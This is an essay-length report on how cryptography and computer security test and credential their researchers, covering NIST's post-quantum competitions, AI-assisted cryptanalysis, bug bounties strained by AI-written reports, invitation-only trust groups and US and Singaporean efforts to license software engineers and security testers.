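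In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM in Zurich, published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest proposed version of Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. That July NIST chose four other schemes to standardise: CRYSTALS-Kyber for encryption, and CRYSTALS-Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. NIST's *Third Round Status Report* lists SIKE among four more schemes kept for further study. Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium used a theorem from 1997 to break SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

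The competition exposed the flaws in both schemes before they became standards, as it was meant to. But each scheme had survived more than four years of public scrutiny in the contest, and experts had known the ideas behind them for longer. NIST might easily have chosen Rainbow if Beullens had taken up the problem a year later.

In August 2024 NIST published three final standards, based on Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+. A fourth, based on Falcon, was still in development in June 2026, according to NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017). In March 2025 NIST picked one more scheme, HQC, from those it had kept for study. SecurityWeek reported that NIST planned to publish a draft HQC standard in early 2026 and a final one in 2027, but NIST's timeline still showed no draft in late October 2026.

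NIST also started a separate competition to widen its choice of signature schemes. The PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025) shows 40 first-round entries and lists 28 countries and territories, including China, Senegal and the United Arab Emirates. Fourteen schemes reached the second round in October 2024, according to *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024). NIST encouraged readers of its public mailing list to break these schemes and to look for errors in their security proofs (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). Nine went on to a third round in May 2026.

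One of the nine, HAWK, lasted two more months. On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattices, the kind of mathematics behind HAWK. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that HAWK-512 would take 2¹⁰⁸ steps, down from 2¹⁵⁰. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but made HAWK too slow or bulky to compete. HAWK's designers withdrew it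 the day after Anthropic's announcement, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

Cryptographers can keep working in the field after their schemes are broken. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists Beullens and Jintai Ding, one of Rainbow's inventors, as submitters of UOV, a surviving scheme. The HAWK attack used methods developed in part by two of HAWK's designers, Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles. A licensing board that punished failure might have driven some of these people out of the field, along with the knowledge that later attacks needed.

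### Conferences and product tests

Much of this work goes through the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society whose yearly CRYPTO conference began in 1981. Anyone can join for a fee, and members elect the directors, who are working researchers. Halevi (2025), in *IACR Statement*, written as a candidate for director, said that he had attended since 1995 and had served as a programme chair of CRYPTO, a role that helps oversee the choice of papers.

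Friedman worried about trades that control their own entry, and a programme committee could also favour its members' friends or favourite topics. But the committee can only reject a paper. A rejected author can still work in the field and publish elsewhere, for example in the IACR's online archive, whose editors check papers only briefly. They approved the HAWK paper three days after it arrived.

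Since 1995, NIST and Canada's signals-intelligence agency have run a programme that validates cryptographic products against a standard called FIPS 140. A company pays an accredited laboratory to test its cryptographic module, the hardware or software that does the encrypting. The laboratory checks, among other things, that the module uses approved algorithms and computes them correctly. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive unclassified data must use validated modules, so for those customers validation works much like a product licence. Validation does not cover the engineers who built the module, and they need no qualification.

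### What public testing misses

Many weak ciphers never get a public test. Schneier's 1998 newsletter describes RapidRemote, a program for controlling an office computer from home, whose makers advertised "layers of sophisticated security features". Encryption was off by default. If a user turned it on, the program applied a cipher that did nothing, so the only secret was a starting value with 256 possibilities. An eavesdropper could have tried them all by hand and then read the user's password. Any competent reviewer would have rejected this, but the company had no obligation to ask one, and its customers could not tell that the encryption was weak.

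A quick review is not much better than none. Schneier on Security's *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes an untrained client who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and the firm broke it again in two days. If he had hired someone less thorough, he might have used the repaired version, believing that experts had approved it.

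The cryptographer Matthew Green argued on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that too few people have worked on the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, including the one behind RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain undiscovered. He noted that the HAWK attack needed only a more thorough use of familiar tools, not new mathematics.

In the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, experts found a flaw and the authorities did not act. Dual_EC_DRBG generates random numbers, which programs use to make keys, and NIST included it in a 2006 standard. It relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and the standard did not explain how they were chosen. In August 2007, at an informal session of CRYPTO, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could know a secret number connecting them. With that number and about 32 bytes of output, they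 could predict everything the generator produced next, including other people's keys.

Cryptographers found the weakness within about a year of the standard's publication, but they could not prove that anyone held the secret number and had no power over the standard. NIST left the generator in. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using the generator, and in 2014 it announced that it would remove the generator from the standard.

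Validation did not protect users from the weakness in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, because laboratories tested whether a product implemented the generator correctly, and a correct implementation contained the weakness. Validation did not always catch incorrect implementations either. In December 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed that the Dual_EC_DRBG generator in their validated module failed whenever a program tried to use it.

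If the report about the NSA is right, the designers of Dual_EC_DRBG were skilled enough to pass any examination in cryptography. Public testing examines designs, so it can sometimes expose a deliberately weakened one, but it can't stop a cryptographer who breaks a cipher from selling the attack to a criminal or a foreign government instead of publishing it.

### Cheap attacks and harmless failures

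Public testing suits cryptography because trying an attack takes few resources. Beullens needed a laptop, and someone who fails to break a cipher loses only time. A successful attack also need not hurt anyone, because cryptographers can attack schemes that nobody uses yet or weakened versions of those in use. Virologists cannot test a laboratory's safety in the same way, because letting a virus escape could harm people.

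Other people can also check many attacks without trusting the attacker. Straznickas and Weis produced a program that recovers a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server, so HAWK's designers could check the attack without knowing whether a lattice expert, a student or an AI model had found it.

Some attacks are much harder to check. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten or more. The improved attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it, and experts have to follow the argument on paper. The model found it in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptographer, then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was right.

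AI is making attacks even easier to produce. The Hacker News (2026) reported on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks on which five AI models each broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the easier schemes and between six and twelve full-strength ones. In Green's experience, models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. Machine-checked proofs may help, though he points out that an expert often still has to confirm that the computer has proved the right statement. If attacks keep getting easier to produce, the people who can check them will have to choose which ones to read, and a newcomer with a genuine result may find it harder to get their attention.

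## How computer security admits and judges its researchers

Unlike cryptographers, who can attack a cipher before anyone uses it, people who look for flaws in software usually study programs that others already depend on, and some have practised on strangers' computers. In the early 1990s, many of the people who knew most about breaking into computers had learned in the hacker underground, and companies tended to treat them as criminals. By the 2010s, without the involvement of any licensing board, companies had come to employ hackers and pay outsiders for reports of flaws.

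### From the underground to the payroll

*Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's 2022 history of the period, draws on dozens of interviews and traces the change to two efforts. Hackers published the flaws they found, openly and in detail. They also worked on their image through stunts, the press, and the labels "white hat", "grey hat" and "black hat", which showed outsiders how willing a hacker was to break the law. In a blog post of the same name, Shostack wrote that he had been present for much of this and had only a small quibble with their account.

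Much of the publishing happened on Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993. The main alternative was to report a flaw to the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, whose advisories tended to be vague. Anyone could post to Bugtraq, and at first nobody screened the messages. Goerzen and Coleman write in *From subversives to CEOs* that people with NASA and university addresses were soon talking with hackers there. Readers could often check a claim by trying it, so the author's job or degree mattered less. Chasin began moderating in June 1995 because of the noise, and moderation later helped keep out stolen credit card numbers and booby-trapped code.

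Critics said publication helped attackers and pressing companies in this way was close to extortion. Supporters replied that the underground already knew many of the methods, so secrecy mainly kept administrators from learning them. Microsoft's behaviour gave the supporters some evidence. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords from a Windows NT machine. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw. That summer its staff met three of its hacker critics over dinner in Las Vegas, and one of them, Peiter "Mudge" Zatko, said he had nearly walked out. Bill Gates did not declare security the company's highest priority until 2002, after years of public embarrassment. Microsoft then hired people from the hacker scene, including Window Snyder, who started a conference to bring in other hackers.

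Snyder had worked at @stake, a consultancy that absorbed Zatko's group, the L0pht. Computerworld's *Hackers Are Your Friends* (2000) reported that @stake employed about two dozen hackers but that no big corporate client would admit to using them. In 2004, a poster on a public mailing list called it disturbing that security firms hired malicious hackers. Carvey (2004), in *Scandal*, replied that companies subject to security regulations should take note of such hiring, although US law did not specifically require them to use a reputable firm for their assessments. InformationWeek reported that when a former systems administrator stood trial for sabotaging UBS PaineWebber's trading network, his lawyer attacked the investigation because a former hacker from @stake had worked on it. The jury convicted the administrator.

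The hackers' success depended on timing as well as skill. Goerzen and Coleman point out that the dotcom boom, fears about the year-2000 bug and the attacks of September 2001 all brought money into security just as the hackers were becoming respectable.

### What a reputation consists of

An employer who can't judge a hacker's skill directly can look at several informal credentials. The simplest is credit for finding a vulnerability. Since 1999 the non-profit MITRE has run Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list that numbers each publicly known flaw. The CVE record or the product maker's announcement often names the finder. This is good evidence that the person found a real flaw, but it doesn't show how hard the flaw was to find, and a patient beginner can collect many credits from neglected software.

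Some CVE numbers do not correspond to a security flaw. In 2023 somebody obtained one for an old bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. A US government database at first rated the bug 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but curl's developers did not consider it a security problem. People also want the numbers for their own sake. In Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, the rules for two private mailing lists where people report flaws, the organisers ask reporters not to use the lists just to get a CVE number.

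A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a valid flaw. Netscape offered one for its browser in 1995, and platforms such as HackerOne now run bounties for many organisations and rank the hackers who take part. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* lists 477 reports to curl's bounty, which began in 2019. His team confirmed 73 of them, or about 15 per cent, and the programme had paid $84,260, an average of $1,220 per flaw. Bounties test whether someone can find and explain a flaw that matters to the owner, but not whether they can design a secure system. When two equally able people find the same flaw, a bounty usually pays only the first. Rankings also favour people who have time to send many reports.

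Capture-the-flag contests give every team the same problems. Teams break into deliberately weak programs and recover a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves that they succeeded. The hacker conference DEF CON has hosted a famous contest since 1996. The contests harm nobody and let beginners practise legally, but they differ from real research because players know that each puzzle has a solution. A researcher studying a real product may spend months without knowing whether there is anything to find. A team's score also doesn't show which members did the work.

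A conference talk shows whether someone can find something new and defend it. At Black Hat in 1997, Microsoft's head of Windows NT architecture interrupted a hacker's talk to dispute his account of an encryption mechanism. Few examining boards would test a candidate so directly. But reviewers choose talks from written proposals, and they may prefer a dramatic attack on a car or a cash machine to a more useful result on a duller subject.

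Private certificates most resemble a conventional professional qualification. To earn the CISSP, a candidate must pass a written exam covering eight areas of security, show five years of relevant paid work (a degree can replace one of them), and get an endorsement from an existing member of ISC2, the body that awards it. The certificate suits a manager who needs to know a little about every area of security, but someone can hold it without ever having found a flaw. ISC2 has also asked applicants whether they have been involved with criminal hackers, a question that could have counted against some founders of the industry.

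The OSCP, from the training company OffSec, is a practical examination. Candidates get almost 24 hours to break into computers on a test network, then another 24 to write a report. Because the examiners planted the weaknesses in these machines, the test measures command of known methods more than the ability to discover new ones.

The CISSP is a certification rather than a state licence, though some governments have tried to make security testers hold a licence. The US Defense Department requires an approved certificate for many of its security posts, so the certificate works like a licence for those jobs. It accepts the CISSP for some of them.

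### Groups that admit members by invitation

The most sensitive information circulates in trust groups, private mailing lists that people join when existing members vouch for them. The Conficker Working Group is one of the best documented. Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), infected millions of Windows computers starting in November 2008. Each day the infected machines used a formula to generate 250 internet addresses and checked them for new instructions. Defenders worked out the formula and registered the addresses before the worm's author could use them. They had reason to keep their plans private because the author was adapting the worm to defeat them.

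The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 of the group's members. When its mailing list started in January 2009, nearly everyone on it knew one another. One person estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the names would turn up in similar efforts. These existing ties let the group start quickly, but the group left out useful people. One researcher who joined more than a month late explained that "nobody invited us". When the research institute SRI International published an analysis of the Conficker worm that many members read, nobody from SRI belonged to the group.

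The worm's author then released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 countries' domains. The group needed help from the organisations that ran those domains, many of them strangers, and by late March at least 300 people were on the list. Some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. Members split into smaller groups, which let them vet people again. About a dozen largely self-selected people made the main decisions and settled disputes about their own membership by consensus.

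Members considered the effort a success because the author never gained control of the whole network, though millions of machines remained infected. But in March volunteers failed to register a few addresses, and more computers updated to the new version. Nobody could discipline the volunteers, and one member said that anyone forced to do something would quit.

The linux-distros list, one of the two that Openwall describes, has written rules. Its members produce versions of the Linux operating system and receive early warning of flaws so that they can prepare repairs. It works roughly as follows:

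1. An applicant's system must have users outside the applicant's own organisation and a record, at least a year long, of releasing security repairs within ten days of a flaw becoming public.
2. Someone already on the list, or an unaffiliated person who has been active for years on its public counterpart, must vouch for at least one of the people applying.
3. The application goes to the public list for discussion.
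4. A member may share a warning only with colleagues who need it to prepare the repair and who accept the same terms. Customers and the rest of the company may not know.
5. Secrecy lasts 14 days at most. The person who reported the flaw must then publish enough detail for everyone else to fix it.
6. A member who leaks information must tell the list and the reporter at once, investigate, and explain how to prevent another leak.

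Need-to-know rules can be hard to follow inside a large company. Solar Designer (2017), in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*, confirmed that putting a secret flaw on a bug tracker that all employees could read would break the rules. Vouching is easy for insiders. Bhat, in *Membership application for linux-distros*, asked to add a VMware colleague and vouched for him because they had worked together for several years. A volunteer for a smaller system held off applying because he could not promise the time and thought nobody on the list knew him well enough to vouch for him.

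Applications are discussed in public, so the gatekeepers have to explain their decisions. In *Request for linux-distros list membership*, Roland (2014) wrote on behalf of a small company that had just been turned down while Amazon was admitted. He called the reasoning fair and said he might reapply. In *linux-distros list membership application*, Linderud (2023) took part in a similar debate about CIQ's Rocky Linux team, which is now a member.

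An expelled member loses the early warnings, and members seem reluctant to expel anyone for inactivity alone. When a representative of MontaVista offered to leave because the company's public notices were months behind, Seifried (2012) declined the offer in *Request for linux-distros vs openwall org membership*, adding that he had forgotten the company was on the list. Leaks bring a harsher response. In 2012 Microsoft expelled the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech from a programme that gives security companies advance details of flaws, because the firm had broken its confidentiality agreement. An expelled company can still sell security products.

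### What computer-crime law forbids

A researcher's reputation does not replace legal permission to access a computer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US statute, punishes people who deliberately access a computer without authorisation and obtain information or cause damage. Only the computer's owner can give that authorisation. A certified expert who breaks into a hospital's network uninvited may therefore be committing a crime, while a schoolgirl who does so under the hospital's bounty rules is not. Testing a copy of a program on one's own machine is usually legally safer, although copyright law can restrict bypassing a digital lock to examine it.

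In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify. Protection depends on what the person did and why, not on a certificate or an employer, so it extends to amateurs as well as professionals. But the department can change the policy without Congress, the policy does not bind state prosecutors, and a company can still sue.

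### How disclosure became a norm

Full disclosure on Bugtraq could leave users exposed until a repair was ready, but keeping flaws secret gave makers little reason to hurry. Most professionals now accept a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a repair, and they publish at an agreed time. If the maker stalls, the finder may publish anyway. The coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, began with a 90-day deadline in 2014.

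No licensing board enforces this norm. Bounty programmes generally pay only people who keep quiet until the owner allows publication, and employers and conference reviewers notice who behaves recklessly. Makers know that a researcher who gets no answer can publish. The norm probably lasts because each side can hurt the other. Governments later supported it by placing duties on organisations. In 2020 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to publish instructions for reporting flaws and to promise not to take legal action against people who tried in good faith to follow them.

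### Who got in, and what went wrong

Open entry brought in people whom a conventional profession might have missed. In 2019 Santiago Lopez, a self-taught 19-year-old from Argentina, became the first person to earn $1 million through HackerOne. But entry was never equally open, because bounties favour people who can afford months of uncertain income and trust groups favour those who have the right contacts.

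Companies have also used the courts against researchers. In 2005 Michael Lynn's employer agreed to cancel his Black Hat talk on flaws in Cisco's routers, so he resigned and gave it. Cisco and the former employer sued him, and he agreed not to discuss the subject further. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order that stopped three MIT students from describing weaknesses in its ticket system at DEF CON. The organisers had already handed out the slides, so, as at Stanford in 1977, legal pressure kept students from speaking but did not keep their results secret. A judge let the order lapse ten days later.

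A researcher can also sell a flaw to a broker, who typically resells it to a government that wants to break into phones or computers. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. That is about 2,000 times curl's average bounty, though for a much rarer kind of flaw. Such sales can be legal, but they depend on the maker not learning of the flaw. The seller therefore gets no CVE credit, ranking or talk, and a very skilled researcher may be almost unknown.

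Some trusted insiders have turned to crime. Peter Williams was a senior manager at Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for Western governments. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. He had sold at least eight components of such tools to a Russian broker. He had probably passed far stricter vetting than most independent researchers face. Two months later, two American security professionals pleaded guilty to conspiring in ransomware attacks. One had managed responses to cyberattacks, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs. Their jobs had taught them how victims behave, and testing their skills would not have revealed the danger.

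### AI-written reports and the bug bounty

A bug bounty works as a test of skill only if a plausible report is hard to write. Language models have made it easy. The database company Turso, which closed its bounty in May 2026, said that a worthless report takes perhaps a minute to generate and costs its staff hours to read and answer, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*

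The curl team confirmed more than 15 per cent of the reports it received in earlier years but less than 5 per cent in 2025, Stenberg wrote when he closed the bug bounty. In a talk covered by LWN, he described how he had first tried to discourage bad reports. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, although Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

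The quality of the reports then recovered. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that the confirmed share was back at 15 to 16 per cent, while reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Those figures imply that confirmed flaws were arriving at least six times as fast as the year before. Almost every report involved AI, and the reports were now detailed enough that somebody had to take them seriously. By late May the team was getting more than one a day, and Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying that he was working more than ever.

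Better models probably explain much of the improvement, but curl had also stopped paying, which may have driven away people who were only after money. Google's experience fits the second explanation. According to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026), Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026, until at least early 2027, saying that automated submissions were increasing and the vast majority were invalid. However, Google's programme covers different software, and the company gave no confirmation rate to compare with curl's.

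Even a valid report is now weaker evidence about the person who sent it. In June 2025 an AI system built by the company XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking, though XBOW's staff checked its reports before sending them. In April 2026 Google began asking for short reports with a reproducer, a piece of code or input that triggers the flaw. Staff can then test the claim without assessing the person who made it, much as cryptographers could run the program that broke HAWK-256. Daniel Andrew of the security company Intruder told IT Brew that worthless reports cannot contain a good reproducer, but he accepted that the rule might exclude some real flaws, mostly less important ones. Shubham Shah of Searchlight Cyber warned that skilled hunters may lose interest if companies take too long to notice their serious findings.

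Requiring a reproducer, a test case that triggers the reported bug, does not stop someone from sending many bad reports under different names. Bans failed at curl because banned users could open new accounts for free. Checking legal identities would make bans harder to evade, and AI companies already do this before giving security researchers access to their less restricted models. But identity checks would also discourage some of the pseudonymous newcomers whom bug bounties were unusually good at letting in.

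## Attempts to license software engineers and security testers

Bug bounties and reputations leave each customer to decide whom to trust. Since the late 1990s, several governments have tried to decide this by law, first for software engineers and later for security testers. These efforts had little effect in the United States. Singapore, Malaysia and Ghana now license security testing, and the British government gets a similar result by being selective about whom it hires.

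### Texas licenses software engineers

Texas has licensed engineers since 1937, when a gas explosion at a school in New London killed about 300 people, most of them children. A licensed engineer is called a professional engineer, or PE. In June 1998 the state's licensing board became the first in the country to recognise software engineering as a specialty.

Callers then asked the board whether they could still call themselves software engineers. Speed's *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* gave the board's answer that only licensed engineers could use an engineering title without restriction or offer engineering services. The rule did not stop anyone from writing software, and programmers employed by a company could usually continue working as before.

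Few people applied for the Texas licence in software engineering. No examination in the field existed yet, so applicants relied on a waiver for people with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree. Texas had created the waiver to admit Canadian and Mexican engineers under the North American Free Trade Agreement. In May 2002 the board's website listed 44 licensed engineers whose specialty was software. There was little sign that companies were leaving the state because of the licence, as opponents had predicted they would, but the rule affected so few people that companies had little reason to leave.

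### Why the ACM objected

The Texas board asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help it design an examination. In May 1999 the ACM's council said that licensing software engineers was premature and would not solve problems of software quality and reliability. A year later the ACM left the joint committee working on the question, complaining that the committee now mainly served the Texas board. The council also worried that the public would take a licence as a promise that its holder could produce dependable software, which nobody yet knew how to guarantee.

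The ACM had set up a task force on software that can kill people, such as the code in aircraft and medical implants. Its chairs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, explained its position on licensing in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* in 2002. Many of the task force's reasons concerned the existing licence for professional engineers, the only one available.

A candidate for that licence normally had to pass an eight-hour examination on the fundamentals of engineering, including chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Studying for it would leave little time for computer science, and many competent software engineers had no computing degree, let alone an engineering one. The second examination, on professional practice, had to be multiple choice because candidates had gone to court over subjective marking. Knight and Leveson doubted that multiple-choice questions could test skill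 in safety-critical software. Examiners typically took three years to update an examination, by which time parts of it would be out of date. Most states granted the licence for life.

A better examination would not have met all their objections. Nearly every state exempted engineers employed by companies, which write almost all safety-critical software, so most of the people whose mistakes could bring down an aircraft would not need the licence. If legislators removed the exemption, they would have to decide which people on a software project needed a licence. The article lists testers, project managers, and people who use spreadsheets as unclear cases.

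One complaint is that the licence reaches too few people, and the other is that it could reach too many. Both can be right, because the existing law covered hardly anyone who mattered, and it was hard to write a broader one with sensible limits. Walling and colleagues had the same difficulty twenty years earlier when they tried to define who counted as a cryptographer.

Knight and Leveson also expected licensing to expose software engineers to malpractice suits. American judges had refused to hear such claims against programmers, reasoning that malpractice means falling below the standards of one's profession and that software engineering was not a licensed profession. Licensing would remove that defence. Engineers would need insurance, which in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year, and insurers would press them to follow whatever practices juries had approved. Over time, lawyers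 might have more say than engineers about how to write safe software. That is a real drawback, but someone injured by a faulty implant might see the right to sue the engineer as the main benefit of licensing.

The task force unanimously opposed licensing and suggested other approaches, including government oversight, better education, and independent inspection of products that contain software. Inspecting an aircraft's software, for example, avoids having to decide which of its hundreds of contributors needed a licence.

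### What supporters said in reply

David Parnas, a software engineer who taught for many years in Canada, thought the ACM's side had given up too easily. He argued in *Software Engineering* (Parnas, 2021) that most software was "simply terrible" and that the public needed the same protection from bad programmers as from bad electricians. Many places forbid unlicensed people to rewire someone else's house because faulty wiring starts fires, and few people object to this on civil rights grounds.

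He agreed with his opponents that efforts to write down a body of knowledge for software engineering would fail, because programmers know too many facts and many of those facts are tied to tools that will be obsolete in a few years. He proposed licensing people for what they can do. A board would agree on a list of lasting capabilities, accredit degree courses that teach them, and discipline licensed developers who practise badly.

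His other condition was what he called demand-side legislation, a law allowing only licensed people to provide certain products or services. Without one, he wrote, progress on licensing developers is almost inconsequential. The ACM task force's figures support this. In 2001 about 40 per cent of American civil engineers held the licence, but only 10 per cent of electrical engineers did. Designs for roads and buildings often need a state agency's approval, and a licensed engineer has to authorise them. Electrical engineers working for manufacturers seldom face such a rule.

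Parnas's best-known example is less convincing. He cited the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software is blamed for two crashes that killed hundreds of people. The software pushed the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor, but that was a decision about the design of the whole aircraft, and competent programmers could have written exactly what Boeing asked for. A licence might still have helped if it had given an engineer both the duty and the standing to refuse, and Parnas expected some employers to dislike licensing for that reason. But the aircraft had also passed a government safety review, so product approval, which many opponents of licensing prefer, failed too.

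Experience in Canada also shows that a board that starts licensing before anyone has agreed on the required capabilities may admit the people who most resemble its existing members. By 2002 Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers who specialised in software, far more than Texas. Most had trained in fields such as electrical engineering, and few had studied computer science.

### A national examination that few people took

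Supporters of licensing eventually got a software engineering exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the exams that state boards use, approved it after ten boards sent letters of support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The Texas board, two IEEE bodies and the National Society of Professional Engineers developed it. Twelve people took the first exam in April 2013, and six passed.

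Attendance at the software engineering PE exam stayed low after the first sitting. NCEES reported in 2018 that 81 candidates had taken the exam in five sittings, about 16 a year, and that only 19 had registered for that April. Its rules call for a review when fewer than 50 people take an exam for the first time in each of two consecutive sittings. The council's directors accepted a recommendation to drop the exam, and NCEES last offered it in April 2019. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) and later writers repeat the figure of 81, which seems to leave out the last two sittings, but a few dozen more candidates would still leave the total low.

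IEEE-USA partly blamed the fundamentals examination, which candidates had to pass first. It covered subjects such as thermodynamics, and many good software engineers were unprepared for it. IEEE-USA directed those who had passed it to the computer engineering exam instead of the software one. Difficulty can't fully explain the low numbers, though. Supporters counted 40 states that, by 2013, required some software engineers to hold a licence. If that requirement had applied to many people, or if boards had enforced it, far more than 16 people a year would have studied for the exams.

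In *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Hadley (2022) takes this history as a bad sign for licensing AI developers. She names the lack of interest outside Texas, the exemptions and the weak enforcement as likely reasons for the failure. All three suggest that the United States never tried a compulsory licence for software engineers. The record therefore shows that programmers will not get a licence they don't need, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen under a compulsory one.

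### The 2009 Senate bill on security workers

In April 2009, Jay Rockefeller, Olympia Snowe and other U.S. senators proposed a compulsory licence for some security workers in the *Cybersecurity Act of 2009* (S.773). Section 7 would require the Secretary of Commerce to set up a national programme to license, certify and periodically recertify "cybersecurity professionals" within a year of the bill becoming law. Three years after enactment, it would become illegal to provide cybersecurity services without a licence to a federal agency or to any network that the President had designated as critical infrastructure.

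The ban covered employees as well as contractors, so it had none of the exemptions that greatly weakened the engineering licence. Section 7 took up less than a page and did not specify what a candidate had to know, who would set the test, or what conduct could cause someone to lose the licence. The ban's reach depended on the President's list of critical networks. A later version of the bill noted that private companies own more than 85 per cent of the country's critical infrastructure, so a long list could have extended the ban to security staff at banks, power companies and telephone networks.

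An academic would probably not have needed a licence to find and publish a flaw in a commercial product, because she would not have been providing a service to anyone, but she would have needed one to test a power company's network for a week.

The senators scaled back their proposal in stages. By August 2009, network operators were discussing a draft that would have let uncertified people do cybersecurity work but not call themselves cybersecurity professionals. It protected a title, much as Texas did. *Ready to get your federal computer license?* (Kletnieks, 2009) is a reply on the operators' mailing list to a colleague at Verizon who had quoted the clause.

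The version that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in March 2010, as Dark Reading's *Cybersecurity Bill Passes Senate Committee* (2010) reported, no longer threatened individuals. It would have worked as follows:

1. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, would study existing training and certification programmes and report within a year.
2. The President would then set certification requirements for categories of federal security jobs, and owners of critical networks would write requirements for their own staff.
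3. Working groups from each industry would set up private certification programmes, and the President would officially recognise them.
4. Owners of critical networks would report the results of independent audits twice a year.
5. An owner who failed two audits in a row would have to draw up a plan to improve, together with the government and industry groups.

This moved the legal duty from the worker to the employer, and employers that failed to meet it faced more paperwork. Even so, the bill died when that Congress ended in early January 2011. The committee had formally reported it in December 2010, and ProPublica records that it then awaited consideration by the full Senate. The accompanying written report, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cybersecurity Act of 2010* (2010), came out on December 22.

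### The National Research Council's criteria

The National Research Council still produced the kind of study that the revised bill had requested. *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) considered licensing alongside milder measures such as certification, and proposed two conditions that an occupation should meet before anyone tries to professionalize it.

The council set two conditions. First, the occupation should have stable skills and duties, a clear boundary with other occupations, an established career ladder, and ethical standards that its members accept. Second, there should be credible evidence of a problem in the workforce, such as a lack of skill, doubts about whether practitioners are legitimate, or concern that nobody can hold them to account. Frequent break-ins alone don't meet the second condition, because they don't show that computers are insecure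 as a result of unqualified security staff.

Even if an occupation meets both conditions, the benefits of the measure have to outweigh its drawbacks, and the council was concerned about three. Extra requirements keep people out of the occupation. A credential can make an employer falsely certain about who is best for a job. A standard may be out of date by the time a committee agrees on it, or may discourage people from learning anything it leaves out.

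The council concluded that cybersecurity as a whole failed the test. The field was young, its technology and threats changed too quickly, and employers already wanted more workers than they could find. The field was also too varied to treat as a single occupation, as S.773 had done by proposing one programme for all "cybersecurity professionals". Writing security policy and taking apart malicious software require different skills, and employers could learn little about a candidate's ability in either from an examination that covered both.

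But the council did not rule out licensing. It expected parts of the field to become ready for it eventually, and suggested that governments and employers could encourage credentials before requiring them. Many employers already did this by asking for certificates such as the CISSP and the OSCP.

Penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its computers and report how they did it, was a better candidate for licensing than most. The service has a clear start and end, and a contract defines what the tester may access. Accountability is also a clear concern, because a dishonest tester would have a list of the client's weaknesses.

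### Singapore drops the individual licence

In July 2017 Singapore's government published a draft cybersecurity bill that would have licensed "investigative" services, such as penetration testing, and, under lighter rules, "non-investigative" ones, such as monitoring a client's network for attacks. Firms would have needed a licence to offer either kind of service, and individual practitioners would also have needed one to do investigative work.

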